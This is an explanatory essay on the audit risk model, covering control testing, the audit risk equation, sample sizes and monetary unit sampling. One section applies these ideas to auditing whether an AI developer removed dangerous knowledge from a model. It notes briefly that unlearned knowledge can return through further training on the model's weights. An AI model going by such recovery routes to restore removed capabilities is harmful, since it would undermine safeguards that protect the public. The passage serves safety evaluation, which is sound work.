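# The audit risk model: how tested controls reduce direct testing, and what this means for auditing the removal of dangerous knowledge from AI models

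## What auditors test: a company's controls and its figures

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, which report what the company earned, owns and owes. In a financial audit, an independent accountant examines these statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly. Modern auditing developed alongside the large industrial corporation, whose shareholders needed a way to hold hired managers to account. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces it to a British law of 1844, the Joint Stock Companies Act, under which company directors had to give their investors audited accounts.

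An auditor can check a figure directly against the goods, documents and customers behind it. She can also test the company's controls, which are the procedures it uses to prevent and catch its own mistakes. Good controls make a wrong figure less likely, so an auditor who has tested them and found that they work can often do less direct checking. Auditors use the audit risk model to reason about this trade-off. Anyone judging whether an AI developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model faces a similar trade-off, because they can, at least in principle, examine both the developer's procedures and the model itself.

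### What an audit promises

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of listed companies. Its *AS 1000*, which sets out the auditor's general duties, requires the auditor to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the financial statements are free of material misstatement. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, short of certainty. The auditor obtains it by reducing audit risk, the risk of accepting a materially false claim, to an "appropriately low level".

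A misstatement is material if it is large or important enough to matter to the people who use the accounts. PCAOB rules take the test from the US Supreme Court: a fact is material if a reasonable investor would, with substantial likelihood, have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information available. For planning purposes the auditor has to turn this into a sum of money. Take a wholesaler of kitchen equipment with recorded sales of $40 million, and suppose that its auditor sets materiality at $500,000. (All the wholesaler's figures are illustrative.)

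She then sets a lower figure for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because errors that are each below $500,000 can together exceed it. If sales and inventory are each overstated by $300,000, for example, the errors total $600,000. The tolerable misstatement is the most error she can accept in an account without the statements as a whole becoming materially wrong. For the wholesaler's sales, she might choose $250,000.

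"Sales are $40 million" is also too broad a claim to test in one go. Auditors break it into assertions, the specific claims under test. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* sorts these into five categories, which for the wholesaler's sales and the customer debts that arise from them come to roughly this:

- Existence or occurrence: the recorded sales took place.
- Completeness: the company left no sale out.
- Valuation or allocation: the amounts are right.
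- Rights and obligations: the company holds the right to the money its customers owe.
- Presentation and disclosure: the statements classify and describe the sales properly.

The assertion an auditor is testing determines where she has to start. If she picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the goods behind them, she may find sales that never happened. However well she does this, she won't find sales the company failed to record, because they aren't in the ledger. For omitted sales, the PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points her to the shipping documents, where she picks shipments and checks that each one led to a recorded sale.

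### One sale, two tests

Suppose the assertion is occurrence, an obvious concern because managers under pressure to show growth have a reason to invent sales. Each genuine order at the wholesaler leaves a trail: the customer's order, a shipping record that the carrier signs when the goods leave, an invoice, an entry in the sales ledger and eventually a payment. As a control, a clerk must match the invoice to a shipping record and initial it before the sale enters the ledger.

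A test of controls checks whether a control is well designed and whether the staff carried it out as prescribed. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the matching would stop a false sale if the clerk did it properly. The matching would do little good if the clerk could also write shipping records. Stringer (1970), in *Conceptual Aspects of Internal Control Evaluation*, called such duties incompatible because they let one person both make an error and conceal it. To test the operation, the auditor takes a sample of invoices from across the year, looks for the initials, checks whose they are, and repeats some of the matches herself.

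An invoice that nobody matched is a deviation, a case where the company did not carry out the control as prescribed. Some deviations are normal, so the auditor decides beforehand on a tolerable rate, the highest rate she can accept without changing her conclusion about the control. The PCAOB considers 5 percent or less reasonable when she plans to rely heavily on the control and on this one sample, and 10 percent or more when she plans to rely on them less.

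A substantive test directly checks the figures. The auditor draws a sample of sales recorded in the ledger, traces each one to the carrier's signature, and asks the customer to confirm in writing what it owes. The customer's answer carries particular weight because, as the PCAOB notes, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it.

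The result of this test is a dollar amount. In a PCAOB example, an auditor examines every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000 in those 50 items. She multiplies by 20 to project an overstatement of $60,000 for the whole population. That would be well below the wholesaler's tolerable misstatement of $250,000. A projection of $230,000 would also be below the limit, but without a comfortable margin, because the sample may have caught less than its share of the errors.

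Both tests may use the same shipping record, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can produce different results for the same invoice. If the clerk forgot to initial an invoice for ovens that did reach a restaurant, the auditor has found a deviation but no misstatement. This is common enough that the PCAOB tells auditors to expect misstatements at a lower rate than deviations. It is more worrying when the initials are in place on a sale that never happened, because the clerk signed without looking or a manager had the warehouse produce a false record. Stringer acknowledged that people who collude can get around a separation of duties, and that controls may be ineffective against the managers who run them.

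The auditor also can't infer from clean figures that a control works. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2301*, on how auditors respond to the risks they find, she has to test a control directly before calling it effective. The wholesaler's figures may be clean because nobody tried to record a false sale that year, whether or not the clerk was diligent. She may use one sample of invoices to test both the control and the figures, but she has to evaluate the deviations from the control and the dollar errors separately.

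Auditors can also gather substantive evidence more cheaply through analytical procedures, which compare a figure with what other information suggests it should be. Konrath (1990), in *Audit Risk Assessment*, describes a hypothetical computer maker, Clayworth, where this evidence conflicts with the evidence about controls. Clayworth's managers have long supported sound reporting. They have set up an internal audit staff, and the order program will not issue an invoice to a customer without approved credit. Given that record, the auditors might test the sales controls further and then reduce their direct testing of sales and receivables. But Clayworth reports revenue up 10 percent and earnings up 33 percent in a year when the industry's revenue has fallen by 20 percent and its earnings by half. It has also halved its provision for warranty costs, from 2 percent of the cost of sales to 1 percent.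 Konrath worries that commercial pressure has changed the managers' attitude and that they may now override controls that used to work. Because the managers now have a motive to override the controls, the controls' good history is weaker evidence that they still work.

### Three risks and a sample

Auditors distinguish three risks in the wholesaler's case. Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if there were no controls; it is higher for a company whose managers earn bonuses on sales growth. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch such an error, so that the false sale gets past the clerk. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's direct tests miss an error that the controls let through. As the PCAOB's *AS 1101* explains, inherent and control risk have to do with the company, and the auditor can only assess them. She can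 change detection risk by testing more or less, or by choosing better tests. When she judges inherent and control risk to be higher, she has to reduce detection risk further.

She could in theory push it very low by checking every sale. The PCAOB allows sampling when the cost and time of a complete examination, weighed against the harm that a wrong conclusion would do, justify accepting some uncertainty. Otherwise the auditor has to examine everything, but the board considers this seldom the case. In practice she checks every sale big enough to exceed the tolerable misstatement on its own, and samples from the rest.

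Sampling risk is the risk that a sample does not represent the whole. The 50 sales the auditor draws may include a smaller proportion of false ones than the full set of sales does. A larger sample reduces this risk, but not nonsampling risk, which covers the other ways an auditor can go wrong, such as using a procedure that does not fit the assertion or failing to recognise an error in a document. An auditor who cannot tell a forged shipping record from a real one will miss the false sales even if she examines every sale.

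### How the equation entered US standards

Auditors were using evidence about controls to decide how much direct testing to do before they had an equation for it. In 1970 Stringer told the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which then wrote the US standards, that the main purpose of studying a company's controls was to find a basis for relying on them when deciding the extent of audit tests. The institute issued Statement on Auditing Procedure 54 (SAP 54) in 1972, and Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, traces the equation to it. The better-known version came in an appendix to Statement on Auditing Standards 39 (SAS 39), on sampling. It multiplied three risks: that internal control, analytical procedures and the detailed tests would each miss a material error. Its drafters left out inherent risk because they thought it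 difficult and potentially costly to quantify. They treated it as always 100 percent, which they considered cautious. SAS 47, which Konrath dates to 1983, made inherent risk a separate factor, though auditors could still set it at the maximum to avoid assessing it. The PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002, took over the institute's standards, and the four-factor equation is now in the appendix to its sampling standard. The board cautions that the model is not a formula covering every factor that may matter. The appendix uses an audit risk of 5 percent as an illustration; Leslie had already complained that this figure seemed to have become a standard.

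### The same choice for an AI model

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text, some of which may teach it things its developer does not want it to pass on, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The developer can act before or after training. Training-data filtering means removing documents that contain the unwanted knowledge before the model trains on them. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has specified knowledge or abilities. Developers commonly do this with a forget set, a collection of texts or questions that represents the knowledge they want to remove. They adjust the model until it does badly on the forget set while still doing well on everything else. A forget set covers only part of a subject, so a model may fail on every item in it and still be able to answer a question that nobody thought to include. The knowledge can also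 return through relearning, in which someone trains the altered model further on the forget set or related material. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can try this.

Suppose that a developer tells a regulator that its new model cannot help with a certain class of weapon. This claim is an assertion in the auditor's sense, and the regulator's auditor can again look for evidence in two places. She could examine the process by checking whether the filter ran on all the training data, who reviewed the borderline documents, and what the developer did when its own checks failed. Or she could examine the released model by questioning it, trying to trick it, and training it further to see what knowledge returns. Mökander calls the first kind of audit process-oriented and the second technology-oriented. He argues that a workable procedure needs elements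 of both, though the two lines of research are seldom connected.

Testing the filter and testing the model each have a weakness on their own. A filter can run as prescribed and still let through a document that describes the dangerous method in unfamiliar words. Tests of the model assess the harm more directly, but an auditor can try only so many questions and training runs, and someone with more time or skill may recover dangerous knowledge that she could not. She may also struggle to get access to either kind of evidence, since developers want to protect their intellectual property.

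Financial auditors have spent half a century working out how to combine the two kinds of evidence, so their method is worth studying, though their experience alone doesn't justify adopting it whole. Mökander himself warns that such analogies can carry assumptions uncritically from one field into another. An auditor of an AI model has to decide how far good evidence about the developer's process should reduce testing of the model. If she finds that the filter worked as prescribed on every batch of data she checked, how many fewer attacks on the model does she need to try, and is there a minimum she should always try?

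## The audit risk equation and the sample sizes it gives

For a false sale to end up in accounts that an auditor has approved, three things have to go wrong in turn. Someone has to invent the sale, the company's controls have to let it through, and the auditor's own tests have to miss it. The audit risk equation multiplies the chances of these failures, counting only errors large enough to be material:

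AR = IR × CR × DR

AR stands for audit risk, IR for inherent risk, CR for control risk and DR for detection risk. Suppose the auditor of the kitchen-equipment wholesaler thinks that, if there were no controls, false sales would have a 50 percent chance of reaching a material amount. She thinks the controls would fail to stop them 40 percent of the time, and that her own tests would miss what got through 25 percent of the time. Audit risk is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 percent. (These figures, like the wholesaler's others, are illustrative.)

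She can multiply the three numbers because each is the chance of one failure given that the earlier ones have happened. Detection risk, for example, is the chance that her tests miss an error that has arisen and got past the controls. The product is the chance that a material error exists and survives every check. This is lower than the chance that an error exists given that every test has come back clean, which is what a reader of the accounts would like to know.

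When planning an audit, the auditor solves the equation for detection risk. She chooses the audit risk she can accept, assesses inherent and control risk, and calculates DR = AR / (IR × CR). With the figures above, she can allow a detection risk of 25 percent. If she thought the controls were useless and set control risk at 100 percent, she could allow only 10 percent, and she would need more tests or better ones.

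### What each factor measures

The PCAOB's sampling standard defines audit risk for a particular account and the assertions about it. The wholesaler's auditor would therefore use the equation once to assess whether the recorded sales took place, and again to assess whether the company left any out. She chooses the level of audit risk herself, after considering the cost of lowering it and how an error might affect the statements' users.

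The auditor can assess the company's own two risks, inherent risk and control risk, but she can't change them. Inherent risk is assessed as if there were no controls, so she has to ignore the clerk who matches invoices to shipping records. She takes the clerk into account when she assesses control risk. If she believes the controls would prevent or catch a material error about half the time, the PCAOB would have her set control risk at 50 percent. The board assumes that no control is completely effective, so control risk should never be zero.

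An auditor can easily put the wrong percentage into the equation. If she finds that the clerk skipped the matching on 2 percent of invoices, that 2 percent is the deviation rate. Control risk may be much higher, because a manager who forges shipping records can get false sales past a clerk who matches every invoice.

Control risk also differs from the sampling risk in the test of the control, which is the risk that an unusually clean sample leads the auditor to rate the control too favourably. The PCAOB calls this the risk of assessing control risk too low, and AICPA's *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017) also gives its shorter name, the risk of overreliance. In an example from AICPA's guide *Audit Sampling* (1992), an auditor tests three controls over the same account and accepts a 10 percent risk of overreliance in each test. Based on all three results, he decides to rely moderately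 on the controls and sets control risk at 40 percent. He could lower the 10 percent risk that a sample misled him by examining more documents, but that might not change the 40 percent, which is how often he expects the controls to miss a material error even if the samples were right.

The auditor sets detection risk herself through her choice of direct tests, though the PCAOB points out that it also depends on how carefully she carries them out.

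Journal of Accountancy's *Why risk assessment merits increased auditor focus* (2020) gives a shorter version of the equation: audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk. The risk of material misstatement combines inherent risk and control risk. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, used to let auditors assess that combined risk in one step. IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2022) explains that they now have to assess the two parts separately.

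If an auditor does not plan to test the controls, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement*, the Australian text of the same standard, requires her to treat the risk of material misstatement as equal to inherent risk. In the equation, she sets control risk to 100 percent, even if the wholesaler's matching procedure looks sensible on paper.

Inherent risk has a slightly different meaning in the international rules than in the equation. Under the international rules, the auditor places each risk on a spectrum according to how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. According to the IAASB guide, an unlikely error can still rate as a higher inherent risk if it would be very large. In the equation, IR is only a probability, and size is accounted for through the tolerable misstatement. The auditor therefore can't enter a "high"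 rating from the international method into the equation as, say, 90 percent. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to three related standards, on responding to risks, on audit evidence and on analytical procedures. The standard that requires the separate assessments is not one of the three.

### From risks to an allowable miss rate

Detection risk covers everything the auditor does to check the figures directly, so it does not yet tell her how large a sample to draw. The appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard splits it in two:

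AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AP, analytical procedures risk, is the chance that a material error which got past the controls also gets past her analytical procedures and any other direct tests apart from the sample. TD, test-of-details risk, is the chance she can allow that the sample then misses it as well. To find TD, she divides:

TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

(The letters vary between sources. In the AICPA's 1992 guide AR means analytical review, and audit risk appears as UR, for "ultimate risk".)

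The appendix works out TD for an audit risk of 5 percent and an inherent risk of 100 percent. This is most of its table:

| Control risk | TD if AP = 30% | TD if AP = 50% | TD if AP = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | sample may be unnecessary | sample may be unnecessary | 50% |
| 30% | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 100% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

The board cuts off the decimals, so its 16 percent is really 16.7. In the bottom right cell, the auditor relies on the sample alone, so she can accept only a 5 percent risk that it will miss a material error. When control risk is 10 percent and AP is 50 percent, the other factors already multiply to 5 percent, so the equation requires no sample. An auditor who skipped the sample for that reason would base her opinion on two percentages that she had estimated by judgement.

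The PCAOB also says the equation is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors", and presents it only as something that some auditors find useful in planning. The equation leaves out the choice of test, so two clients could have the same numbers in it and still call for different tests. The Journal of Accountancy article describes two clients for whom the auditor rates as high the risk that the allowance for customers who won't pay is wrong. One has poor controls over granting credit, so any of its customers might be a bad risk, and a broad random sample suits it. The other sells to several companies in a struggling industry, so the auditor does better to concentrate on those accounts and sample the rest more lightly.

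Within those limits, an auditor can use the equation to compare plans. The AICPA guide gives the example of an account with control risk of 30 percent and analytical procedures that would miss a material error 80 percent of the time. With inherent risk still at 100 percent, TD is 0.05 / (0.30 × 0.80), or 21 percent. If the auditor adds another analytical procedure that lowers AP to 60 percent, TD rises to about 28 percent. To decide whether the smaller sample justifies the extra procedure, the auditor needs to know how many items to test at each TD.

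### How many invoices

Suppose the wholesaler's auditor decides she can accept up to 5 percent of the invoices in the sales ledger being false. This is her tolerable rate, p. If exactly 5 percent are false, an invoice drawn at random has a 95 percent chance of being genuine. The chance that two in a row are genuine is 0.95 × 0.95, and the chance that n in a row are genuine is 0.95^n, or (1 − p)^n in general.

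A run of genuine invoices is what would lead her to accept the ledger, so she needs the chance of such a run to be no more than TD. She sets (1 − p)^n equal to TD and takes logarithms of both sides to get n:

n = ln(TD) / ln(1 − p)

She rounds up because she can't examine part of an invoice. The table below assumes an audit risk of 5 percent. IR and AP are both 1, which means no credit for low inherent risk or for analytical procedures, so only control risk varies.

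| Control risk | TD | n from the formula | Invoices to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 58.4 | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 44.9 | 45 |
| 30% | 16.7% | 34.9 | 35 |
| 10% | 50% | 13.5 | 14 |

The first row agrees with the AICPA guide, which also gives 59 items for a 5 percent risk, a 5 percent tolerable rate and no expected errors. The tolerable rate is the share of false invoices she can tolerate, and the risk is the chance that she accepts a ledger containing that share. She would be less likely to accept a worse ledger. If 10 percent of the invoices were false, the chance of drawing 59 genuine ones would be about 0.2 percent.

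When p is 5 percent, each halving of control risk lets the auditor examine about 13.5 fewer invoices, whatever the starting level. A fall from 100 to 50 percent saves as many invoices as a fall from 20 to 10 percent. Halving control risk doubles TD, and 13.5 genuine invoices in a row halve the chance of a miss (0.95^13.5 is almost exactly 0.5). Halving control risk therefore lowers audit risk as much as examining 13.5 more invoices and finding them all genuine.

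The tolerable rate has a much stronger effect. With TD at 5 percent, the AICPA guide gives 29 items for a tolerable rate of 10 percent, 74 for 4 percent and 149 for 2 percent, so halving the rate roughly doubles the sample. An auditor who wants to be sure that an error is very rare has to examine many items even if the controls are good. In the AICPA's comparison of plans, the extra analytical procedure would cut a sample at a 5 percent tolerable rate only from 31 items to 25, so it would be worth doing only if it cost little.

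The size of the ledger does not appear in the formula. The chance of drawing a false invoice depends on the proportion that are false, which stays nearly constant as she draws unless the ledger is small. The AICPA guide gives figures for a slightly larger sample, one that leaves room for a 1 percent error rate. The auditor needs 64 items from a population of 100, 87 from 500, 90 from 1,000, and 93 from either 5,000 or 100,000. The guide therefore advises against testing a fixed percentage of a population. Testing 1 percent would mean examining one item out of 100, which is far too few, and 1,000 out of 100,000, which is far more than she needs.

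The formula assumes that she draws the invoices at random, so that nobody can steer her away from the false ones, and that she recognises every false invoice she draws. The PCAOB appendix assumes that failures of recognition are negligible because firms supervise their staff and control the quality of their work. If forgeries fool her half the time, a ledger with 5 percent false invoices looks to her like one with 2.5 percent, and she has a 22 percent chance of missing the problem with a sample of 59 invoices, instead of 5 percent.

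### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

A clean sample of 59 invoices is evidence about the proportion of invoices that are false, but the wholesaler's auditor needs to know how much money is misstated, because her tolerable misstatement for sales is $250,000. Suppose the ledger holds 20,000 invoices worth $40 million, and a manager has added 40 false ones of $10,000 each. They total $400,000, which is over her limit, but make up only 0.2 percent of the invoices. A random sample of 59 would have an 11 percent chance of including at least one.

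Monetary unit sampling, which the AICPA guide calls probability-proportional-to-size sampling, deals with this by treating every dollar as an item. The auditor draws dollars from the $40 million, each with the same chance of selection, and examines the whole invoice that each selected dollar belongs to. A $10,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be examined as a $1,000 one.

The sample-size formula still applies, with p now the tolerable misstatement as a share of the total. For the wholesaler that is $250,000 out of $40 million, or 0.625 percent. Auditors usually take a shortcut and divide the tolerable misstatement by a reliability factor to get a sampling interval. For a 5 percent risk and no expected errors, the factor is 3. (The factor is the natural logarithm of TD without its minus sign. For 5 percent that is 2.996, which the guide rounds to 3.) The wholesaler's interval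 is $250,000 / 3, or about $83,333. The auditor picks a random dollar within the first $83,333 of sales, then selects the invoice containing that dollar and the invoice containing every 83,333rd dollar after it, to the end of the ledger. She is certain to select any invoice at least as large as the interval. She makes 480 selections, compared with 478 under the exact formula.

With those 480 selections, she would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing all of the manager's false sales, which make up 1 percent of the dollars. If she had drawn 480 invoices at random without regard to their size, the chance would have been about 38 percent.

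The international rules also allow monetary unit sampling. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian text of the international sampling standard, notes that the number of items in a large population ordinarily makes almost no difference to sample size, but that in monetary unit sampling a larger total value requires a larger sample unless materiality rises in proportion. If the wholesaler's sales doubled to $80 million and its auditor kept her limit at $250,000, she would be looking for an error half as common among the dollars, so she would need twice as many selections.

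The auditor can only draw dollars that are on the books, so she is unlikely to find errors that make a figure too small, and she cannot select an invoice recorded at zero. The AICPA guide recommends testing zero balances separately if they matter, and says that an auditor who expects understatements has to adapt the sample design.

The wholesaler's case also shows when relying on controls saves work. With control risk at 50 percent, the auditor would need about 370 selections instead of 480, and at 10 percent about 110, so each halving of control risk saves roughly 110 invoices. In the earlier example, with a tolerable rate of 5 percent, she could save at most 45 invoices by lowering control risk from 100 to 10 percent. If she had to test the control on 59 invoices to justify that reduction, she would examine more documents in total, though testing a control may take less time per document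 than confirming a sale with a customer. The AICPA guide warns that a long series of control tests can take more effort than it saves in direct testing.

### When the auditor expects some errors

All these sample sizes are the minimum for an auditor who expects to find no errors, and a sample fails if it contains even one. Suppose 1 percent of the invoices in a ledger are false and the auditor can accept up to 5 percent. She has a 45 percent chance of finding at least one false invoice among her 59 and concluding that the ledger may be unacceptable. Auditors call this the risk of incorrect rejection. The PCAOB treats it as a matter of efficiency, because the extra work that follows would ordinarily lead her to the right answer.

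If she expects a few errors, she can draw a larger sample at the start and allow for them. The cost rises quickly as the rate she expects gets closer to the rate she can tolerate. These are the AICPA guide's figures for a tolerable rate of 5 percent and a sampling risk of 5 percent:

| Expected error rate | Sample size |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 |
| 1% | 93 |
| 1.5% | 124 |
| 2% | 181 |
| 2.5% | 234 |
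| 3% | 361 |

Distinguishing 3 percent from 5 percent takes much more evidence than distinguishing zero from 5 percent. The guide's table is for tests of controls. The guide says the largest sizes are only illustrations and does not suggest that samples of 234 or 361 would be worth their cost.

In monetary unit sampling, the auditor allows for expected error in dollars. The guide's example is an account of $500,000 with a tolerable error of $15,000. If the auditor expects no errors, the interval is $5,000 and the sample has 100 items. If he expects about $3,000 of error, he multiplies this by an expansion factor of 1.6, which adds a margin for sampling risk, and subtracts the resulting $4,800 from the tolerable error. The remaining $10,200 gives an interval of $3,400 and a sample of 147 items.

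An auditor's conclusion after finding a deviation depends on how many she allowed for beforehand. The PCAOB gives the example of 60 items tested against a tolerable deviation rate of 5 percent. If the auditor finds no deviations, she may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5 percent is acceptably low. If she finds two or more, she may conclude that this risk is too high. The board does not say what to conclude from exactly one, but the formula behind the sample sizes can be used to work it out. A population with a true rate of 5 percent would produce no deviations in 60 items about 5 percent of the time, no more than one about 19 percent of the time, and no more than two about 42 percent of the time. Even one deviation is therefore too many for an auditor who wanted a 5 percent risk.

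The wholesaler's auditor would be in the same position. After a single error, the AICPA's reliability factor for a 5 percent risk rises from 3.00 to 4.75. If one of her 480 selections were a wholly false sale, she could rule out only total error above 4.75 × $83,333, or about $396,000, instead of $250,000. She could no longer accept the sales figure based on the sample.

### What large firms do

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked the sampling experts at six international accounting firms, including the Big Four, how their firms set sample sizes. The experts answered using confidence levels, which are 100 percent minus the sampling risk, so 95 percent confidence in a direct test means a TD of 5 percent.

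For tests of controls, the firms mostly asked for 90 to 95 percent confidence, planned for no deviations, and set tolerable rates between 5 and 10 percent. These choices lead to samples of 22 to 59 items. Confidence levels for direct tests varied much more. Each firm's highest level was at or near 95 percent, but the lowest levels ranged from 30 to 63 percent across firms. The firm with the 30 percent level used it when inherent and control risk were low and analytical procedures were effective. It asked for 95 percent when control risk was high, analytical procedures were ineffective and the assertion carried significant risks.

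In that firm's range, a confidence level of 30 percent means that the sample may miss a material error 70 percent of the time. For audit risk to stay at 5 percent, the other three factors must multiply to about 7 percent. An auditor could come close by setting inherent risk at 50 percent, control risk at 30 percent and AP at 50 percent, none of which looks extreme by itself. At a tolerable rate of 5 percent, she would then examine 7 items, compared with 59 under the firm's strictest setting.

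Four of the six firms emphasised statistical methods for direct tests, mainly monetary unit sampling. But most samples contained between 10 and 100 items, far fewer than the 480 that the wholesaler's auditor would need if she relied on her sample alone. Samples can be this small because the firm also relies on controls and analytical procedures, or because the tolerable misstatement is a larger share of the account than in the wholesaler's sales. For instance, with no expected errors and a 5 percent risk, 100 selections are enough when the tolerable misstatement is 3 percent of the total. One firm required its staff to examine at least 25 revenue items in audits under PCAOB standards, even if they had also used analytical procedures.

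The firms also disagreed about how much error to plan for. Two often planned for none, while another allowed for 20 percent of the tolerable misstatement, so two firms could choose quite different sample sizes for the same account. One expert told Christensen and colleagues that audit teams sometimes ignore a small error in a sample because they don't see that it could be material once they project it to the whole account and add an allowance for sampling risk. The survey is a decade old and covers the firms' policies, which their staff may not always have followed.

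Auditors don't have to work with explicit probabilities. The PCAOB accepts nonstatistical samples, whose size the auditor chooses by judgement, but ordinarily expects them to be at least as large as a well-designed statistical sample. Under the AICPA guide's rule of thumb for such samples, the auditor divides the value of the account by the tolerable error, then multiplies by 3 for substantial assurance from the sample, 2.3 for moderate assurance or 1.5 for little. These multipliers are for accounts with little or no expected error and correspond to TDs of about 5, 10 and 22 percent. An auditor who chooses "moderate" because she places some reliance on controls is implicitly using the audit risk equation.

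The weak point is the number for control risk. The AICPA guide suggests 10 to 30 percent when controls warrant substantial reliance, 20 to 70 percent for moderate reliance and 60 to 100 percent for limited reliance or none. Two auditors who agree that the wholesaler's controls deserve moderate reliance could therefore choose 20 percent and 70 percent. At a tolerable rate of 5 percent, with no credit for anything else, the first would examine 28 invoices and the second 52. The formula gives both sample sizes with equal precision, and only evidence about how well the controls work can show which auditor's figure is closer to the truth.

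## What an auditor must establish before relying on a control

An auditor must treat control risk as 100 percent until she has evidence for a lower figure. AS 2301, the PCAOB's standard on responding to risks, applies this rule when the necessary controls are missing or don't work, and also when she lacks the evidence to tell.

An auditor usually doesn't have to seek a lower assessment of control risk, and may test the company's figures more heavily instead. But direct tests alone can't settle some assertions. For example, if a company creates and processes its sales only in electronic form, the records she would check may come from the same systems whose errors she is looking for. She then has to test the controls over those systems.

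To justify a lower control risk, the auditor first chooses the controls that matter for the assertion. She then establishes that their design could stop a material error and that staff carried them out throughout the period for which she relies on them. The more she plans to rely on a control, the more persuasive her evidence must be.

### Choosing controls and testing their design

The PCAOB's *AS 2110*, on identifying risks, suggests that the auditor find where errors could arise by asking "what could go wrong?" At the wholesaler, a salesperson could enter an order that nobody placed, staff could bill one delivery twice, or a manager could add a sale directly to the ledger. The clerk's matching might stop the first two, but it can't stop the third because he never sees it, so the auditor needs to find another control, such as a review of manual ledger entries. A credit check on customers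 won't help much with any of the three, because it mainly concerns whether customers can pay, which belongs to the valuation assertion.

An auditor doesn't have to test every control she finds. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits that include an opinion on the controls themselves, lets her skip redundant ones. If the finance director compares each month's sales with the carrier's bills closely enough to reveal a material amount of false sales, the auditor could test that comparison without testing the clerk's work.

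Auditors often test a control's design with a walkthrough. The wholesaler's auditor follows one sale from the customer's order to the ledger, using the same documents and computer systems as the staff, and at each important step asks the staff what they are supposed to do. Suppose the clerk tells her that he matches each invoice to a shipping record but never marks the record as used. One delivery of ovens could then support two invoices, and he would approve both however careful he was. The auditor would not find this flaw by checking a sample of invoices for initials, because every invoice would have them.

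The PCAOB considers a walkthrough usually enough to judge a control's design and confirm that the company uses it. But tracing one sale out of 20,000 provides little evidence about the rest, so unless the risk is low, the auditor needs more evidence that the control worked all year.

### Four kinds of evidence

When testing operation, the auditor asks whether staff carried out the control as designed and whether they had the authority and competence to do it. The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily give, from least to most:

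1. Inquiry: she asks the clerk how he matches invoices.
2. Observation: she watches him do it.
3. Inspection: she examines invoices for his initials and looks at the shipping records.
4. Re-performance: she repeats the matching herself.

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. A clerk may describe the written procedure instead of what he does when he is busy. He may not know that his holiday replacement skipped the control, or he may be lying. In each case the auditor would hear the same answer that a diligent clerk would give.

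When the auditor watches the clerk match invoices to shipping records, she learns that he can do it, but she sees his work only on a day when he knows she is there. His initials cover the other days, but they prove only that he signed. If she repeats the matching, she can find invoices that he should have stopped. But when an invoice agrees with its shipping record, the paperwork is the same whether he checked it or signed without looking. She learns more from invoices that didn't match, because she can see whether he sent them back.

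Leslie proposed going further. He doubted that auditors needed to test separately whether staff followed the procedure if controls meant to detect errors were regularly finding them and managers were dealing with them properly. Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, replied that this might be acceptable in some circumstances, but warned that employees in a badly run company may record detections that never happened or report "errors" that were not errors. An auditor who uses a log of rejected invoices as evidence therefore has to check it against the original documents.

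Some controls leave no documents to inspect. Separation of duties is one example, and the PCAOB says that sampling generally doesn't apply to it. The auditor has to combine inquiry with other evidence, such as watching who does what.

### Why clean figures don't show that a control works

If an auditor finds no false sales in the ledger, the PCAOB's rule bars her from inferring that the clerk kept them out. The rule makes sense because the ledger would often be free of false sales even without him.

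Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor thinks the matching is equally likely to stop every false sale or none. If inherent risk is 50 percent, the ledger would be free of material error half the time with a worthless control and always with a perfect one. Even if her own tests miss nothing, a clean ledger raises the probability that the control works only from 50 to 67 percent. If inherent risk is 10 percent, the probability rises only to 53 percent. The rarer errors are, the less she can learn about a control from their absence. She would also be counting the same evidence twice if she lowered control risk because the figures were clean and then used the lower control risk to justify testing those figures less.

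Errors in a company's figures are more informative about its controls than clean figures are. Under PCAOB rules, a material false sale that the controls would have missed is a sign of a serious weakness in them. The PCAOB also notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than that it works. Clean figures still have a limited use, since the auditor may consider them when deciding how much to test a control.

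### Covering the whole period

Suppose the clerk leaves in mid-December and nobody matches invoices for the last two weeks of the year. If sales arrive evenly, 3.8 percent of the year's invoices go unmatched, which is within a tolerable rate of 5 percent. But a manager who is short of a sales target has the most reason to invent sales in those two weeks, so the auditor must consider why deviations happened as well as how many there were. If she draws 60 invoices from the whole year, she has about a 10 percent chance of picking none from those weeks, and if she did all her testing in October, she is certain to miss them.

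Auditors often test controls before the year ends. They must then decide what further evidence they need for the rest of the year, which depends on how much time is left, whether the control has changed and how heavily they plan to rely on it. When the risk that a control has stopped working is low, the PCAOB accepts that inquiry alone might be enough to update the stronger evidence the auditor already has from the earlier months.

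Evidence from previous years can reduce the auditor's work, but the PCAOB still expects new evidence each year about the design and operation of any control she relies on. She needs more new evidence if the clerk has changed, the volume of sales has grown or the account has a history of errors.

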